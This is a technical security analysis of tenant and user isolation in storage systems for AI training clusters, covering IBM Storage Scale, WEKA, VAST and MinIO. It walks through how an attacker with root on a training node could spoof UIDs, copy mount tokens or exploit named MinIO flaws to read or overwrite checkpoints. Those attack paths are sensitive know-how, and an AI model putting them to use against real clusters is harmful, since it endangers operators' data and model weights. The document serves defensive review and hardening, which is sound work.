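- CVE-2026-14375 concerned the check of certificates when one cluster's software contacts another's management interface, so someone on the network path could insert false replies.
- CVE-2026-14437 let a remote attacker read arbitrary files on the system with a specially crafted web address.

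Their scores range from 5.4 to 6.5. The fileset flaw scores 5.4, but it deserves more attention from a provider with many tenants than that score suggests, because filesets separate the tenants. It also affects release 5.2.3.9, which repaired the fixed token, so a site that installed the August update but nothing later would still have the flaw.

The year before, CVE-2025-1137 had allowed logged-in users to run privileged commands in releases 5.2.2.0 and 5.2.2.1 under certain configurations. According to IBM's *Security Bulletin* on CVE-2026-33186, releases 5.2.3.8 and 6.0.1.0 fix an authorization flaw in a library that the S3 service uses.

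A flaw outside Storage Scale may matter as much as any of these. IBM's *Security Bulletin* on CVE-2026-31431, which IBM scored 7.8, warns that a bug in the Linux kernel's encryption code could let an ordinary local user become root on Storage Scale System appliances. Training nodes running an affected kernel would have the same bug, and an attacker who exploited it there could read the cluster's private key, the only proof of identity the storage cluster requires.

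## WEKA: tenants, mount tokens and network checks

WEKA requires users to log in before they can mount a tenant's file system. By default, Lustre accepts any client that connects, and Storage Scale checks a key that every node of a tenant cluster shares. WEKA's login at least identifies a person, but it controls only the mount, which opens the file system to a whole machine. WEKA's security guides do not cover how the servers then decide whether a user may open a given file.

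### Tenants and their administrators

A WEKA tenant is a set of file systems, user accounts and security settings on hardware shared with other tenants. In version 5.0, WEKA called tenants organizations and allowed up to 256 of them, according to its *Organizations management*. WEKA's *Native multi-tenancy management* describes a later upgrade that turns organizations into tenants without copying data. Every cluster has a root tenant from the start, which is unrelated to the Unix root account.

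A cluster administrator runs the hardware and creates the tenants. A tenant administrator creates the file systems and users inside one tenant. WEKA claims that cluster administrators cannot read tenants' data, but this describes the permissions in its software, so a customer should not rely on it for protection against a dishonest provider. According to WEKA's *Multi-tenancy cluster-level administration*, the cluster administrator sets the tenant administrator's first password, so they could log in with it until somebody changes it.

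Cluster administrators may also have root on the storage servers. WEKA's *Security hardening* warns that without an external key server, every storage server keeps the key that protects the file systems' keys in plaintext on its disk. Each tenant can use its own key server, which removes the plaintext copy from disk, but WEKA's software must still hold working keys in memory.

### From login to mount

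WEKA's *Multi-tenancy tenant-level administration* describes how a user mounts a file system that belongs to a tenant other than the root tenant.

1. The user runs `weka user login` on the client with a user name, a password, the name of the tenant and the address of a storage server.
2. If the password is correct, the command saves an authentication token on the client, by default in `~/.weka/auth-token.json`.
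3. The user runs `mount -t wekafs` with the name of the file system. The mount command finds the token in that file and presents it to the cluster.
4. The cluster allows the mount if the token belongs to the right tenant.

A mount token shows that somebody logged in as a particular user of one tenant. WEKA's *Mount authentication for organization filesystems*, written for version 4.1, states that each token relates to a specific organization and that users from other organizations cannot mount that organization's file systems.

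The file contains two tokens. According to WEKA's *Obtain authentication tokens*, the access token, which authorizes mounts, is valid for only five minutes. The refresh token can be used to get new access tokens and lasts a month by default, so an attacker who copies the file has up to a month to use it.

WEKA describes nothing that ties a token to the machine where the user logged in. An attacker with root on one node could copy the token file and probably mount any of the tenant's file systems, including ones that node never used, from any machine that passes the network checks described below. In version 5.0, any user with the "Regular" role could mount an organization's file systems. If the token belongs to a tenant administrator, the attacker could also create a new user account and keep using it after the administrator's password changes.

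Two practices make credentials easier to steal. The documented login command includes the password, so the shell may save it in its history and other users on the node may see it in the list of running programs. If one machine mounts file systems for several tenants, WEKA also lets the administrator store a token for each tenant there and choose between them with the `auth_token_path` option. Anyone with root access to that machine can then copy all the tokens.

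An administrator can cancel a user's tokens with `weka user revoke-tokens`. WEKA says this logs the user out and makes saved tokens useless for new mounts, but does not mention existing mounts. After a token theft, the administrator should therefore also disconnect every machine the attacker may have used.

### The root tenant may need no login

Authentication is optional for file systems in the root tenant, where an administrator turns it on with the `--auth-required` flag. The current edition of WEKA's *Manage filesystems using the CLI* says the flag has no effect in other tenants because their users must always authenticate. It lists no default, but the version 5.0 edition gives the default as "No". Since the flag is still optional, a new file system in the root tenant probably still needs no login unless the administrator requires one.

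This matters most to a company that bought WEKA for its own staff and never created a tenant. In version 5.0 all its file systems would be in the root organization, where WEKA says that mounts do not require authentication. Any machine that can reach the storage servers and run the client software could then mount the company's checkpoints. The fix for an existing file system is one command:

```
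weka fs update checkpoints --auth-required yes
```

The cluster administrator can also require authentication for all of a tenant's file systems with `--enforce-fs-authentication`. It is unclear what this adds for tenants whose users must always log in. An administrator can check whether a file system is protected by trying to mount it from a machine without a token.

Some sites may prefer to restrict mounts by network address, which needs no login. WEKA's rules can allow or deny address ranges for a tenant or a single file system, but WEKA admits any client that matches no rule. For example, a single rule that allows `10.0.1.0/24` does not keep out a machine at `10.0.9.7`. To block other machines, the administrator has to add a rule that denies everyone, placed after the rules for permitted machines because WEKA applies the first match. New rules do not close existing connections, and an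 attacker with root may be able to take over a permitted address.

### Opening a file after the mount

A training node normally uses WEKA's native client, which makes the file system look like a local one. A WEKA guide describes this client as "part of the cluster". Unix permissions apply to the files, but neither that guide nor WEKA's *Security overview* explains whether the storage servers verify the UID behind a request.

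WEKA's servers probably do not verify which user opens a file. One user's token opens the mount, but everyone with a job on the node can then use it, so the token does not show who opened a file. The client's kernel has that information, and unless WEKA has a second, undocumented proof of identity, its servers rely on the identity the client reports, as Lustre's do by default. WEKA can read users' UIDs from a company's LDAP directory, a central list of accounts, but does not describe comparing them with incoming file requests. The two guides also do not mention root squash for the native client, so a customer should ask whether UID 0 keeps its root privileges.

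WEKA offers Kerberos only for NFS, and only in the root tenant. Other tenants can export their file systems over NFS, but without Kerberos or access control lists (ACLs), which specify what individual users and groups may do. Their NFS requests carry numeric UIDs and GIDs. A provider's customers, who share the cluster with other customers, therefore have weaker user authentication over NFS than the provider's own staff can have.

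ACLs can also protect less than a researcher expects, because WEKA stores them in different formats for different protocols. Suppose a researcher on a Windows workstation restricts a dataset to two colleagues through SMB. What a training node then sees depends on the setting for the SMB service:

| SMB setting | Where WEKA stores the list | What the native client sees |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | In a separate attribute of the file | No list |
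| POSIX | In the file's Unix metadata | The list, in Unix form |
| Hybrid | In both places | A translation of the Windows list |

With the Windows setting, a user on the training node whom the researcher excluded may still be able to read the dataset if the ordinary permission bits allow it. If a site uses hybrid mode for both SMB and NFS, each protocol's updates override the other's. WEKA recommends the POSIX setting for both. With any of these settings, an attacker with root can switch to the UID of one of the two colleagues.

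WEKA also lists "mandatory access control", a term that usually means rules that users, including file owners, cannot change. Under this heading it includes administrative roles, address rules, S3 policies and the login banner, most of which control who may administer or connect to the cluster. Only its support for SELinux on client machines resembles the usual meaning. SELinux could stop a hijacked training job from reading another user's token file, but an attacker with unrestricted root can turn it off. WEKA does not describe a server-side check of a client's SELinux policy like the one in Lustre's nodemaps.

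### Network spaces

Organizations in WEKA 5.0 separated users and data but ran on infrastructure that WEKA described as "shared and trusted". The newer tenant model adds network spaces, each with a name, a VLAN and a range of IP addresses. The cluster administrator creates each space and assigns it to a tenant, which can have several.

The addresses in the range belong to the storage servers, and WEKA tells administrators not to assign them to clients. In a Lustre nodemap, the range lists the clients. WEKA checks the VLAN on which a client's traffic arrives, and two tenants can use the same IP addresses if their VLANs differ. A mount from outside the tenant's VLANs fails even if the user has valid credentials.

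As on Lustre, this check is reliable only if the switches are configured correctly. The storage servers' ports have to carry every tenant's VLAN, but a port for a rented machine should carry only that customer's VLAN.

Administrators should also confirm that the check is on. In one guide, WEKA describes it as automatic once a tenant has a network space, but in another it lists the check as a separate switch called Enforce Network Space Access. Administrators should check changes to network spaces too. If a storage server cannot apply a new network space, the cluster undoes the whole operation. If an edit fails, the cluster raises an alert but does not undo the edit, and some servers might still use the old VLAN until somebody resolves the alert.

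WEKA's S3 interface is an exception because clients can reach it through the cluster's default network as well as through a tenant's VLAN. A stolen S3 key might therefore work from places where a stolen mount token would fail. S3 service account keys do not expire, but administrators can limit what each may do and can issue temporary credentials instead.

### The join secret

As on Lustre, a false storage server might receive pieces of other users' files. WEKA guards against this with a join secret, a password that all the storage servers share. According to WEKA's *Secure cluster membership with join secret authentication*, the administrator sets the secret when creating the cluster or later, and a new server must supply it to join. The administrator can also limit joining to listed addresses, so that a leaked secret alone is not enough.

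A cluster has no join secret unless the administrator sets one, and WEKA does not support join secrets on cloud deployments. Join secrets also do not apply to training nodes that only mount file systems, since WEKA advertises that the mount command needs no separate credential to join the cluster.

WEKA also sells NeuralMesh Axon, which runs the storage software on the GPU servers. In this setup, the join secret does little to stop an attacker with root on a training node, because that attacker already has root on a storage server. Using Axon for tenants who rent whole machines with root access would therefore be much riskier than using separate storage servers.

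### From one node in tenant A to tenant B

Suppose an attacker has root on a training node that belongs to tenant A and uses VLAN 101. Tenant B uses VLAN 102. Each tenant has a network space, the administrator has turned on the VLAN check, and the node has already mounted one of tenant A's file systems. The attacker first wants user 20017's checkpoint, `step-5000/shard-0042`, and then tenant B's data.

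| What the attacker tries | Check that applies | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to UID 20017 and opens the checkpoint | File permissions, using the UID from the node | Reads and writes |
| Mounts another of tenant A's file systems with a token from the node | Token, VLAN and any address rules | Succeeds unless a rule excludes the node |
| Mounts tenant B's file system with tenant A's token | The tenant in the token | Refused |
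| Mounts it with a stolen tenant B token | VLAN | Refused |
| Tries again with traffic labelled VLAN 102 | The switch | Refused if the switch rejects the label |
| Sends forged requests for tenant B's data through tenant A's connection | Not documented | Unknown |

The attacker needs no token to read the checkpoint because the node has already mounted the file system. Encryption probably does not help either, since a client must be able to decrypt the files that its users open.

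A company that wants to keep its model weights from most of its staff should therefore put them in a separate tenant with its own VLAN and nodes. A separate file system in the same tenant protects them less, because any staff member's token may be enough to mount it.

Knister raised the same problem of forged requests about Storage Scale. WEKA says it enforces tenant isolation on the path that carries file data as well as in its management software. A forged request will fail if each storage server checks that the request's tenant owns the data. WEKA's description is not detailed enough to show whether the servers do this, and outsiders cannot inspect the code.

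### Independent evidence

Nearly everything known about WEKA's access control comes from WEKA. There appear to be no published CVEs for its file system and no public independent tests of how well it separates tenants. This lack of reports does not show that WEKA is safer than Lustre or Storage Scale, which both have long lists of published flaws. Anyone can read Lustre's code, but outsiders would need a licence and a test cluster to examine WEKA's, and a vendor may tell customers about flaws privately.

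Without WEKA's help, a customer with root on a test node can run one command to check whether the servers accept another user's UID. Trying to mount from the wrong VLAN would show whether the network check works. Testing forged requests would require a modified client, so a provider with hostile tenants should ask WEKA for the report of any outside penetration test that included forged requests.

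## VAST: tenants identified by address, NFS identity and certificates

VAST is easier to judge from outside than WEKA because training nodes normally reach it over NFS, whose handling of identity is publicly documented. VAST supports NFS versions 3 and 4.1, according to VAST Data's *NFS Overview*, and can serve the same data over several protocols at once, including S3. Unless the operator requires Kerberos, an attacker with root on a node can send VAST a false UID using an unmodified client and an ordinary mount.

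VAST first identifies a client's tenant from network addresses and, if the operator chooses, a certificate. WEKA instead takes the tenant from a login token.

### Assigning a request to a tenant

Clients connect to virtual IP addresses, which VAST spreads over its front-end servers and moves to another server when one fails. An administrator groups these addresses into pools and can reserve a pool for one tenant. VAST Data's *Overview of Tenants* gives these rules:

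1. If the client connects to an address in a tenant's own pool, VAST compares the client's source address with that tenant's client ranges and refuses a client outside them. If the tenant has no ranges, VAST skips this check.
2. If the client connects to a shared pool, VAST searches the client ranges of all tenants, which may not overlap. It assigns the client to the tenant whose range matches and rejects a client that matches none.
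3. If the operator has configured certificates for the whole cluster, a field in an NFS client's certificate must also match the tenant's ID.

Suppose tenant A has the client range `10.1.0.0/16` and its own pool, which starts at `10.50.1.10`. Tenant B has the client range `10.2.0.0/16` and uses a shared pool that starts at `10.50.9.10`. The cluster does not use certificates.

| Client's address | Address it connects to | Result |
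|---|---|---|
| `10.1.4.7` | `10.50.1.10`, tenant A's pool | Tenant A |
| `10.2.8.3` | `10.50.9.10`, the shared pool | Tenant B |
| `10.3.0.5` | `10.50.9.10`, the shared pool | Rejected |

The machine at `10.3.0.5` could also try to connect through tenant A's pool. VAST would refuse it under the first rule. But according to VAST Data's *Multi-Tenancy Considerations*, a guide for AI cloud providers, a pool reserved for one tenant ignores client ranges, which would let the machine in as tenant A. VAST Data's *NFS Consideration for Multi-tenancy* supports the stricter rule, which requires both the pool and the source address to match. An operator can find out which rule applies by trying to mount from an address outside the range.

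Checking the source address matters because a client chooses the address it connects to. On Lustre, an attacker has to take an address from the victim's range. On VAST, if nothing checks the source address, an attacker on tenant B's node can mount tenant A's address, `10.50.1.10`. VAST Data warns that any client that can reach a tenant's pool may see all of that tenant's views (the directories it has opened to clients) unless ACLs or network isolation prevent it. Each pool can have its own VLAN, so the operator can configure the switches to keep tenant B's machines off tenant A's network.

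VAST Data recommends reserved address pools for 10 to 20 tenants. A cluster can have about 2,000 virtual addresses, enough for 500 pools of four, so larger providers share pools and identify tenants by client address range. The network must then stop clients from faking their addresses. If customers use the same private addresses, these must also be translated to unique ones before the traffic reaches VAST. If one physical machine hosts virtual machines for several customers and sends all their traffic from one address, VAST cannot reliably tell the customers apart.

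### What a view policy allows

A view makes one directory available over one or more protocols. Each view has a view policy, a set of rules that several views can share. A client can use a view only if the view belongs to the client's tenant and the policy allows the client's machine.

VAST Data's *Creating View Policies* describes separate host lists for each protocol. For NFS, an administrator can list which machines may read and write and which may only read. Entries can be addresses, host names, subnets or named groups of machines, and `*` stands for every machine. Narrower entries override broader ones. If the policy squashes root for `*` but lists `10.1.4.7` under "No Squash", root on that machine keeps its privileges. If two entries are equally narrow, the more restrictive one applies.

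Some fields admit everyone when an administrator leaves them empty, and others admit nobody:

| Empty field | Effect |
|---|---|
| Address pools in the view policy | Clients from all pools can reach the policy's views |
| Host rules, on a new installation | No machine can connect over that protocol |
| Host rules, on an upgraded installation | Every machine can connect over that protocol |
| Client ranges of a tenant with its own pool | VAST does not check the source address |
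| Tenant of an address pool | Any tenant can use the pool |

The first row is less dangerous than it looks, because VAST still assigns clients to tenants before it applies the policy. The empty field matters when one tenant has separate pools for training nodes and office workstations, since both groups can then reach the checkpoints.

New installations therefore deny access by default. However, VAST Data's *Overview* of views and their policies lists read and write access for all hosts, with root squash, as the default. The difference may come from a default policy with those settings that VAST does not create automatically but an administrator can. An administrator who creates it gets an open policy even on a new installation. Sites that upgraded from an older release should look for policies without host rules.

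The squash settings apply only to NFSv3. VAST Data says they are not relevant to NFSv4.1 with Kerberos, partly because Active Directory has no `root` user by default. The company doesn't say what happens to UID 0 over NFSv4.1 without Kerberos. To find out, an administrator can create a file as root over such a mount and check who owns it.

A policy also determines where VAST gets a user's groups. With the `Client` setting, VAST trusts the group numbers in the request. With `Providers`, it looks up the user's groups in the company's directory, so a node cannot falsely claim that user 20018 belongs to group 3100. This does little against an attacker with root, who can claim to be user 20017 instead.

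### The minimum level for NFSv4.1

For NFSv4.1, the view policy also sets the weakest identification VAST accepts. VAST Data's *Kerberos Authentication for NFSv4.1* lists four levels, from plain UIDs to encrypted Kerberos, and a fifth setting, `None`, which also admits anonymous clients.

| Minimum level | Mounts that VAST accepts |
|---|---|
| `None` | Anonymous, plain UIDs (AUTH_SYS) and all Kerberos modes |
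| `System` | Plain UIDs and all Kerberos modes |
| `Kerberos Auth-only` | `krb5`, `krb5i` and `krb5p` |
| `Kerberos Integrity` | `krb5i` and `krb5p` |
| `Kerberos Privacy` | `krb5p` only |

VAST's plain `krb5` authenticates the user on every request, unlike Lustre's `krb5n`. As on Lustre, `krb5i` adds signing and `krb5p` adds encryption.

An attacker will use the weakest method the policy allows. If researchers mount a view with `krb5p` but the policy's minimum is `System`, an attacker on a permitted node can mount the same view with plain UIDs and act as user 20017. To prevent this, the operator has to raise the minimum to at least `Kerberos Auth-only` and block NFSv3 access to the view, because the minimum does not apply to NFSv3.

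Each node then needs a machine account in the company's Active Directory domain, and each user needs an account and a ticket. VAST Data's *Kerberos* describes a free implementation, MIT Kerberos, as an alternative, but MIT Kerberos needs a second directory for user details. VAST leaves a new Kerberos provider disabled until the administrator turns it on.

### Certificates that name the tenant

VAST can also identify a tenant by mutual TLS (mTLS), in which the client and the server each present a certificate. According to VAST Data's *mTLS Authentication for NFS*, the operator gives each tenant a unique ID, chooses the certificate field that will hold it and installs the certificate of the authority that signs the clients' certificates. A tenant B node that takes an address from tenant A's range then fails to authenticate as tenant A, because it has no private key for a certificate with tenant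 A's ID.

Like Lustre's shared keys, the certificate does not authenticate the user. In the cluster-wide setup, one certificate authority serves all tenants, so anyone who can get it to sign a certificate with tenant A's ID can pose as tenant A. Providers should set the tenant ID themselves rather than copy it from a customer's request.

An operator can upload a list of at most 100 revoked certificates to VAST, which does not support the standard method for servers to download such lists. If every node had its own certificate and an attacker copied the keys from more than 100 nodes, the operator would probably have to replace the signing authority.

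Operators can require certificates through a setting in the view policy. Over NFSv3, however, if a parent view does not require TLS or mTLS, VAST allows unencrypted access to the views below it, whatever their own policies require. A new cluster starts with a view that exposes the top directory, `/`, over NFS. An operator who requires certificates only for `/train/checkpoints` could therefore leave that directory accessible without a certificate through the view of `/`.

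Certificates and Kerberos are also hard to combine. A policy that enforces TLS must set the Kerberos minimum to `System` or `None`. The same probably applies to mTLS, which runs on the same encrypted connection. If so, a single policy could require a certificate to prove the tenant or Kerberos to prove the user, but not both.

### What a fast training mount uses

Glenn Lockwood, a specialist in supercomputer storage, describes standard NFS clients as the low-performance way to use VAST. Faster clients use multipathing, which spreads one mount over several servers, and RDMA (remote direct memory access), which lets network cards move data directly between two machines' memory. VAST Data's *Building AI Factories* names both as the means of writing training checkpoints quickly.

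| Mount | Kerberos | Certificates |
|---|---|---|
| NFSv3 over TCP | Not documented | Yes, but naming the tenant requires VAST's own NFS driver |
| NFSv3 over RDMA | Not documented | Not documented |
| NFSv4.1 over TCP | Yes | Yes |
| NFSv4.1 over RDMA | Not documented | No |

The last entry follows from VAST Data's *Configuring TLS Encryption with NFS*, which rules out TLS for NFSv4.1 over RDMA. Even over TCP, operators must ask VAST support to enable certificate-based TLS and must raise the cluster's minimum TLS version from 1.2 to 1.3.

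Juniper's *VAST Storage Configuration* shows a mount on a GPU server in a Juniper laboratory, with eight TCP connections to a range of eight VAST addresses. The server uses VAST's driver, which Juniper credits with a 70 to 100 percent performance improvement. The mount options include neither Kerberos nor TLS. Kerberos would not work with this mount because VAST requires Kerberos clients to mount the cluster by its DNS name, and this server uses a numeric address. The `nolock` option suggests NFSv3.

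This is one laboratory's setup, and there is no public survey of how VAST's customers mount its storage. But the fastest transport cannot be used with certificates on NFSv4.1, and VAST does not document using Kerberos with it. A high-speed training mount therefore most likely sends plain UIDs and relies on network addresses to separate tenants.

### One user over NFS and S3

Each S3 user has a key pair within a tenant, and VAST uses the access key, not an address, to identify both the tenant and the user. For anonymous requests to public data, it identifies the tenant by the bucket's name, which must be unique across the cluster. Checks on pools and client addresses are optional for S3.

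VAST treats the user behind an S3 key as the same user over NFS. On the VAST clusters that the GPU cloud CoreWeave dedicates to single customers, each S3 key belongs to a user account, and one user identity governs access over NFS, S3 and SQL. If user 20017 uploads `shard-0042` with a signed S3 request, user 20017 also owns the file over NFS.

An attacker can get around the S3 signature if the bucket is also open over NFS with plain UIDs. With root on a permitted node, the attacker can switch to UID 20017 and read the file without an S3 key.

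The bucket's own rules may not help. Each view policy has a security flavor, a setting that VAST uses to choose which protocol's permissions count. (Lustre uses the same term for protection on a connection.)

| VAST security flavor | Permissions that VAST checks | Bucket policies |
|---|---|---|
| `NFS` | Unix permission bits | Ignored |
| `SMB` | Windows permissions | Ignored |
| `Mixed Last Wins` | Permissions set over any of the protocols | Ignored |
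| `S3 Native` | Bucket and identity policies, then S3 ACLs | Applied |

With the `NFS` flavor, a team could write a bucket policy that admits only five people and get no protection from it. VAST also silently ignores requests to change an object's ACL over S3, so a researcher who tries to make a checkpoint private this way may believe it worked. Files uploaded over S3 get their permission bits from the view policy or the parent directory. If those bits let everyone read, every user with an NFS mount of the bucket can read the new checkpoints.

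With `S3 Native`, VAST also applies the policies to NFS requests. Reading a file over NFSv3, for example, requires permission for the S3 action `GetObject`. However, VAST checks this permission for the user named in the request, and with plain UIDs the attacker chooses that user. If the setting "Use full path for NFS in identity policies" is off, VAST checks only the bucket's name, so a rule that lets someone read one folder might let them read the whole bucket over NFS.

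If a view requires `krb5p` over NFS but also accepts S3, someone who has copied a user's S3 key can read that user's files without a Kerberos ticket. Model weights are safest in a view that allows only one protocol and has host rules for it. The operator must also check the views above it, because VAST forbids other views at or below a bucket's path but allows them higher up, including the initial view of `/`.

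### Scans and published flaws

There appear to be no published vulnerabilities in VAST's own code and no public independent tests of its tenant isolation. *VAST Cluster 5.2 Security* contains VAST Data's replies to a network scan by Qualys, which sells vulnerability scanners. Such a scan looks for known faults in exposed services and does not test whether one tenant can reach another's files. VAST Data accepted one of the three findings, a disk-quota service that customers can switch off, and called the other two false positives. One of those two concerned a flaw from 2000 in a common Linux file-locking service, which VAST replaces with its own code. VAST Data's *VAST Response to CVE-2021-44228* explains that the Log4Shell flaw of 2021 did not affect its clusters because they contain no Java.

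### How GPU clouds separate their customers

Blocks and Files' *VAST Data goes to Voltage Park* (2025) lists CoreWeave, Lambda, FluidStack, Voltage Park and the Colossus cluster among VAST's users. The article repeats VAST Data's claims of data isolation and encryption at Voltage Park but doesn't explain how either works.

VAST Data's *Why So Many AI Clouds Are Betting on the Same Data Platform* describes security as "tied to where requests originate". This fairly describes how VAST chooses the tenant, but it does not hold for users inside a tenant who connect with plain UIDs.

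CoreWeave's network makes the origin of a request harder to fake. According to NVIDIA, CoreWeave gives each tenant a separate virtual network and enforces the separation on a BlueField DPU, a network card with its own processor. A customer with root on the server does not control the card if CoreWeave has locked it against the host. *ClusterMAX 2.0*, SemiAnalysis' review of GPU clouds, says CoreWeave needs such cards because it rents out bare-metal machines.

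CoreWeave offers VAST in shared and dedicated forms. Many customers share CoreWeave's Distributed File Storage, but each volume can be reached only from its owner's Kubernetes cluster. CoreWeave does not support encrypting traffic between containers and this storage. It encrypts stored data with keys that apply to the whole storage cluster, so a request that VAST assigned to the wrong tenant would still get readable data.

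Two convenience features of the shared service may weaken access control between users of the same customer. Every volume has a trash directory for fast deletion, and VAST grants access to it only to machines that also have "No Squash", so root on a customer's node probably has root privileges on the volume. CoreWeave also takes a snapshot of each volume every six hours and keeps it for 72 hours in a folder that users can open. If a researcher deletes a checkpoint that too many colleagues could read, a readable copy may remain there for up to three days.

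A dedicated cluster has no other customers on its hardware. CoreWeave controls which machines can reach it and leaves user accounts, access rules and encryption in transit to the customer. Audit logging is off by default, so a customer who has not enabled it may not be able to tell which files an attacker opened. Even with logging on, a request with a forged UID would appear under the impersonated user's name or number.

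## MinIO and other self-hosted S3-compatible stores

An S3-compatible object store authenticates requests by signature instead of UID, so it is protected only if the server checks every request correctly. MinIO, a widely used open-source store that teams run on their own machines, has had several flaws in these checks, and its free edition no longer gets fixes.

Some training teams run their own object store to keep data near the GPUs in their data centre, or because their contracts forbid moving it elsewhere. Software written for Amazon's S3 usually needs little more than a new address to work with the local store. ayedo's *MinIO in Maintenance Mode* lists machine learning training data and backups among MinIO's typical uses. A team that runs its own store takes on work that Amazon does for S3 customers, such as watching for security flaws and installing the fixes.

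### What the server has to check

Suppose user 20017 may read every bucket and write to `llm-checkpoints`. The user's data loader only needs to read `tokenized-data`, so the user gives it a temporary credential with a session policy, a list of permissions that narrows the user's own. A service account, a longer-lived key pair that a user creates for a program, can be limited in the same way. The server should allow a request only if both the user's own permissions and the narrower policy allow it.

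1. It verifies the signature.
2. It reads the policies of the user and the bucket. At least one must allow the action, and none may deny it.
3. If the credential has a session policy, that policy must allow the action too.

A thief who copies the loader's credential from a node can then read `tokenized-data` until the credential expires, but cannot touch the checkpoints.

The servers in a cluster also send requests to each other, for example to read part of an object from another server's disks. These requests need their own check, because a client that could impersonate a server would bypass all three steps.

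### The password leak of 2023

When MinIO runs on several machines, they compare their settings at startup. Until March 2023, the function that supplied these settings also gave them to anyone who could reach the server over the network. According to GCVE (2023), which republishes the official record of CVE-2023-28432, the response contained all of the server's environment variables, including the MinIO root password. MinIO's root user is the administrator of the object store, not the operating system's root user (UID 0).

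The flaw affected clusters running releases from 17 December 2019 until the fix of 20 March 2023. It scored 7.5 out of 10 for severity, on the assumption that an attacker could read confidential information but change nothing. The score understates the danger, because anyone with the root password can log in and replace or delete every object.

GCVE (2023) also records CVE-2023-28434, a flaw in uploads through web forms. MinIO keeps its own records in a reserved bucket that users should not be able to write to, but a crafted request could bypass the check on the bucket's name and put an object into any bucket. The attacker needed a credential with permissions on all buckets, and the server's web console had to be on. The flaw scored 8.8 and affected every release before the same fix. The record lists enabling the browser interface as a workaround, but presumably administrators should turn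 it off.

Anyone who obtained the root password through the first flaw also had the permissions needed to exploit the second. In September 2023 the incident-response firm Security Joes reported an intrusion that used both. According to *Hackers Exploit MinIO Storage System Vulnerabilities to Compromise Servers* (The Hacker News, 2023), the unknown attackers used publicly available exploit code and replaced the MinIO software with a modified copy that let them run commands on the machine. *Publicly available Evil_MinIO exploit used in attacks on MinIO Storage Systems* (Paganini, 2023) reports that the method left none of the usual suspicious scripts on the disk, and that virus scanners still did not recognize the file a month after it was first reported. The published accounts do not identify the victim or the data on the server, so it is unknown whether the attackers reached any training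 data.

Security Joes also used Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, to find more than 50,000 MinIO installations reachable from the internet. The count covers every version, so it does not show how many were vulnerable.

MinIO's *Understanding the Attack Vector for CVE-2023-28432 and CVE-2023-28434* (2023) points out that the fix had been available for over five months when the attack became known. But MinIO did not port the fix to older versions released under the permissive Apache licence. In May 2021 it had switched to a licence that obliges companies to publish certain changes to the code, and a company that stayed on an Apache-licensed version to avoid those terms had to accept them or remain vulnerable.

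Attackers kept looking for unpatched servers. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the password leak to its list of exploited flaws on 21 April 2023 and the second flaw on 19 September. In December 2023, GreyNoise's *The Seventh Day Of Tagsmas (2023)* reported regular probes across the company's network of sensors. GreyNoise also found that OpenAI's example code for ChatGPT plugins used a MinIO image from March 2022 that had the flaw, but it knew of no attacks on systems built from the example.

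The Shadowserver Foundation, which runs decoy servers to record attacks, first saw attempts to exploit the password leak on 14 October 2023 and was still seeing them on 22 October 2026. By then they were rare, with GCVE listing one connection that day and an average of two a day over the previous 90 days. These figures count only attempts on decoys, so they don't measure how many real servers attackers have broken into.

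Such scans cannot reach a store behind a company firewall. But every training node must be able to connect to the store, so code on one node could have exploited the leak without root access or a key.

### Uploads without a valid signature

An ordinary signature covers a hash of the object's contents. S3 also lets a client leave the contents out of the signature and send a checksum after them, called a trailer. The encrypted connection then has to protect the contents. This can save a lot of hashing on a large checkpoint, but the client must still sign the rest of the request so that the server can verify who is writing.

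MinIO did not properly check the signature on this type of upload. Wiz's *CVE-2025-31489* traces the flaw to the release of 18 May 2023, which added support for such uploads. GitLab's *CVE-2025-31489* (2025) reported in April 2025 that a client could upload objects with any secret key. An attacker needed only the name of a bucket and an access key ID with permission to write to it. The ID is not secret and can turn up in logs and configuration files.

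A year later, OSV's *GHSA-9c4q-hq6p-c237* (2026) described two more gaps in signature checking for the same upload type, which Arvin Shivram of Brutecat Security found. MinIO's function for unpacking an uploaded archive into a bucket had never included the signature check for this upload type. In ordinary uploads, a client could avoid the check by arranging the request differently. Both gaps date from the change that introduced the upload type, and the 2025 fix missed them.

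An attacker could write only where the owner of the key named in the request could, because according to OSV the server still applies that key's permissions. The official description's phrase "any bucket" is therefore too broad. But MinIO starts with a published default administrator name and password unless the operator sets others. An operator who changed only the password would still be exposed, since the attack needs only the name.

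None of these flaws lets an attacker read anything. For a training team, unauthorized writes may be worse than reads, because an attacker could replace training data or a checkpoint. A team can detect this if it keeps a list of the objects' hashes outside the store and checks the objects against it when loading them.

OSV's advisory suggests blocking this upload type at the load balancer, the machine that distributes requests among servers. Clients can then use the variant that signs the contents, which requires extra hashing. The advisory also recommends giving fewer users write permission, but this only reduces the number of keys an attacker could name.

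### Credentials that escaped their limits

CVE-2025-62506 was a flaw in the third check, the session policy. Someone with a restricted credential could create a new service account for the same user without those restrictions (GitLab, *CVE-2025-62506*, 2025).

In the example above, a thief has the data loader's credential, which may only read `tokenized-data`, and uses it to ask the server to create a service account for user 20017. The session policy does not mention service accounts, so the server should refuse. But according to Debian's *CVE-2025-62506*, the code checked only that the session policy did not deny the action. The server would therefore have created the account with all the permissions of user 20017, and the thief could have overwritten the checkpoints. The new account might also have stayed valid after the stolen credential expired.

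The flaw has a CVSS score of 8.1. It matters for training clusters because a session policy is the usual way to limit the damage if someone steals a key that must be stored on a node. MinIO fixed the flaw in its 15 October 2025 release, the last release of the free edition.

### Forged logins

MinIO can accept logins from a company's login service through OpenID Connect, a common standard. The login service signs a token that names the user, using a private key that only it has, and MinIO verifies the signature with the matching public key. The token also states which signature method the service used, and CVE-2026-33322 arose because MinIO relied on that statement. If the token named an HMAC, MinIO verified it with the client secret, a password that MinIO and the login service share.

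Anyone who knew the client secret could therefore forge a token that the store would accept for any user, including an administrator. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-33322* (2026) scores the flaw 9.8 and gives November 2022 as the first affected release. The advisory text in Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-33322* argues that the secret is easier to get than people assume, and refers to the 2023 password leak. An operator who installed the fix in March 2023 but never changed the client secret could still have been open to forged logins three years later. After such a leak, the operator has to change every secret the server held, including those for other systems.

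According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-33419* (2026), MinIO's replies to login attempts through a company's LDAP directory showed which user names existed, and MinIO did not limit password guesses. A correct guess gave the attacker temporary S3 credentials and, presumably, a password that worked elsewhere in the company.

### The end of MinIO's free edition

In May 2025 MinIO removed most management features from the web console of its free edition, according to It's FOSS. In October it stopped publishing Docker images and other ready-made builds of that edition, so administrators had to compile the fix for CVE-2025-62506, disclosed the same month, themselves. Vonng's *MinIO is Dead* describes automated installations that failed because they depended on an image that MinIO no longer published.

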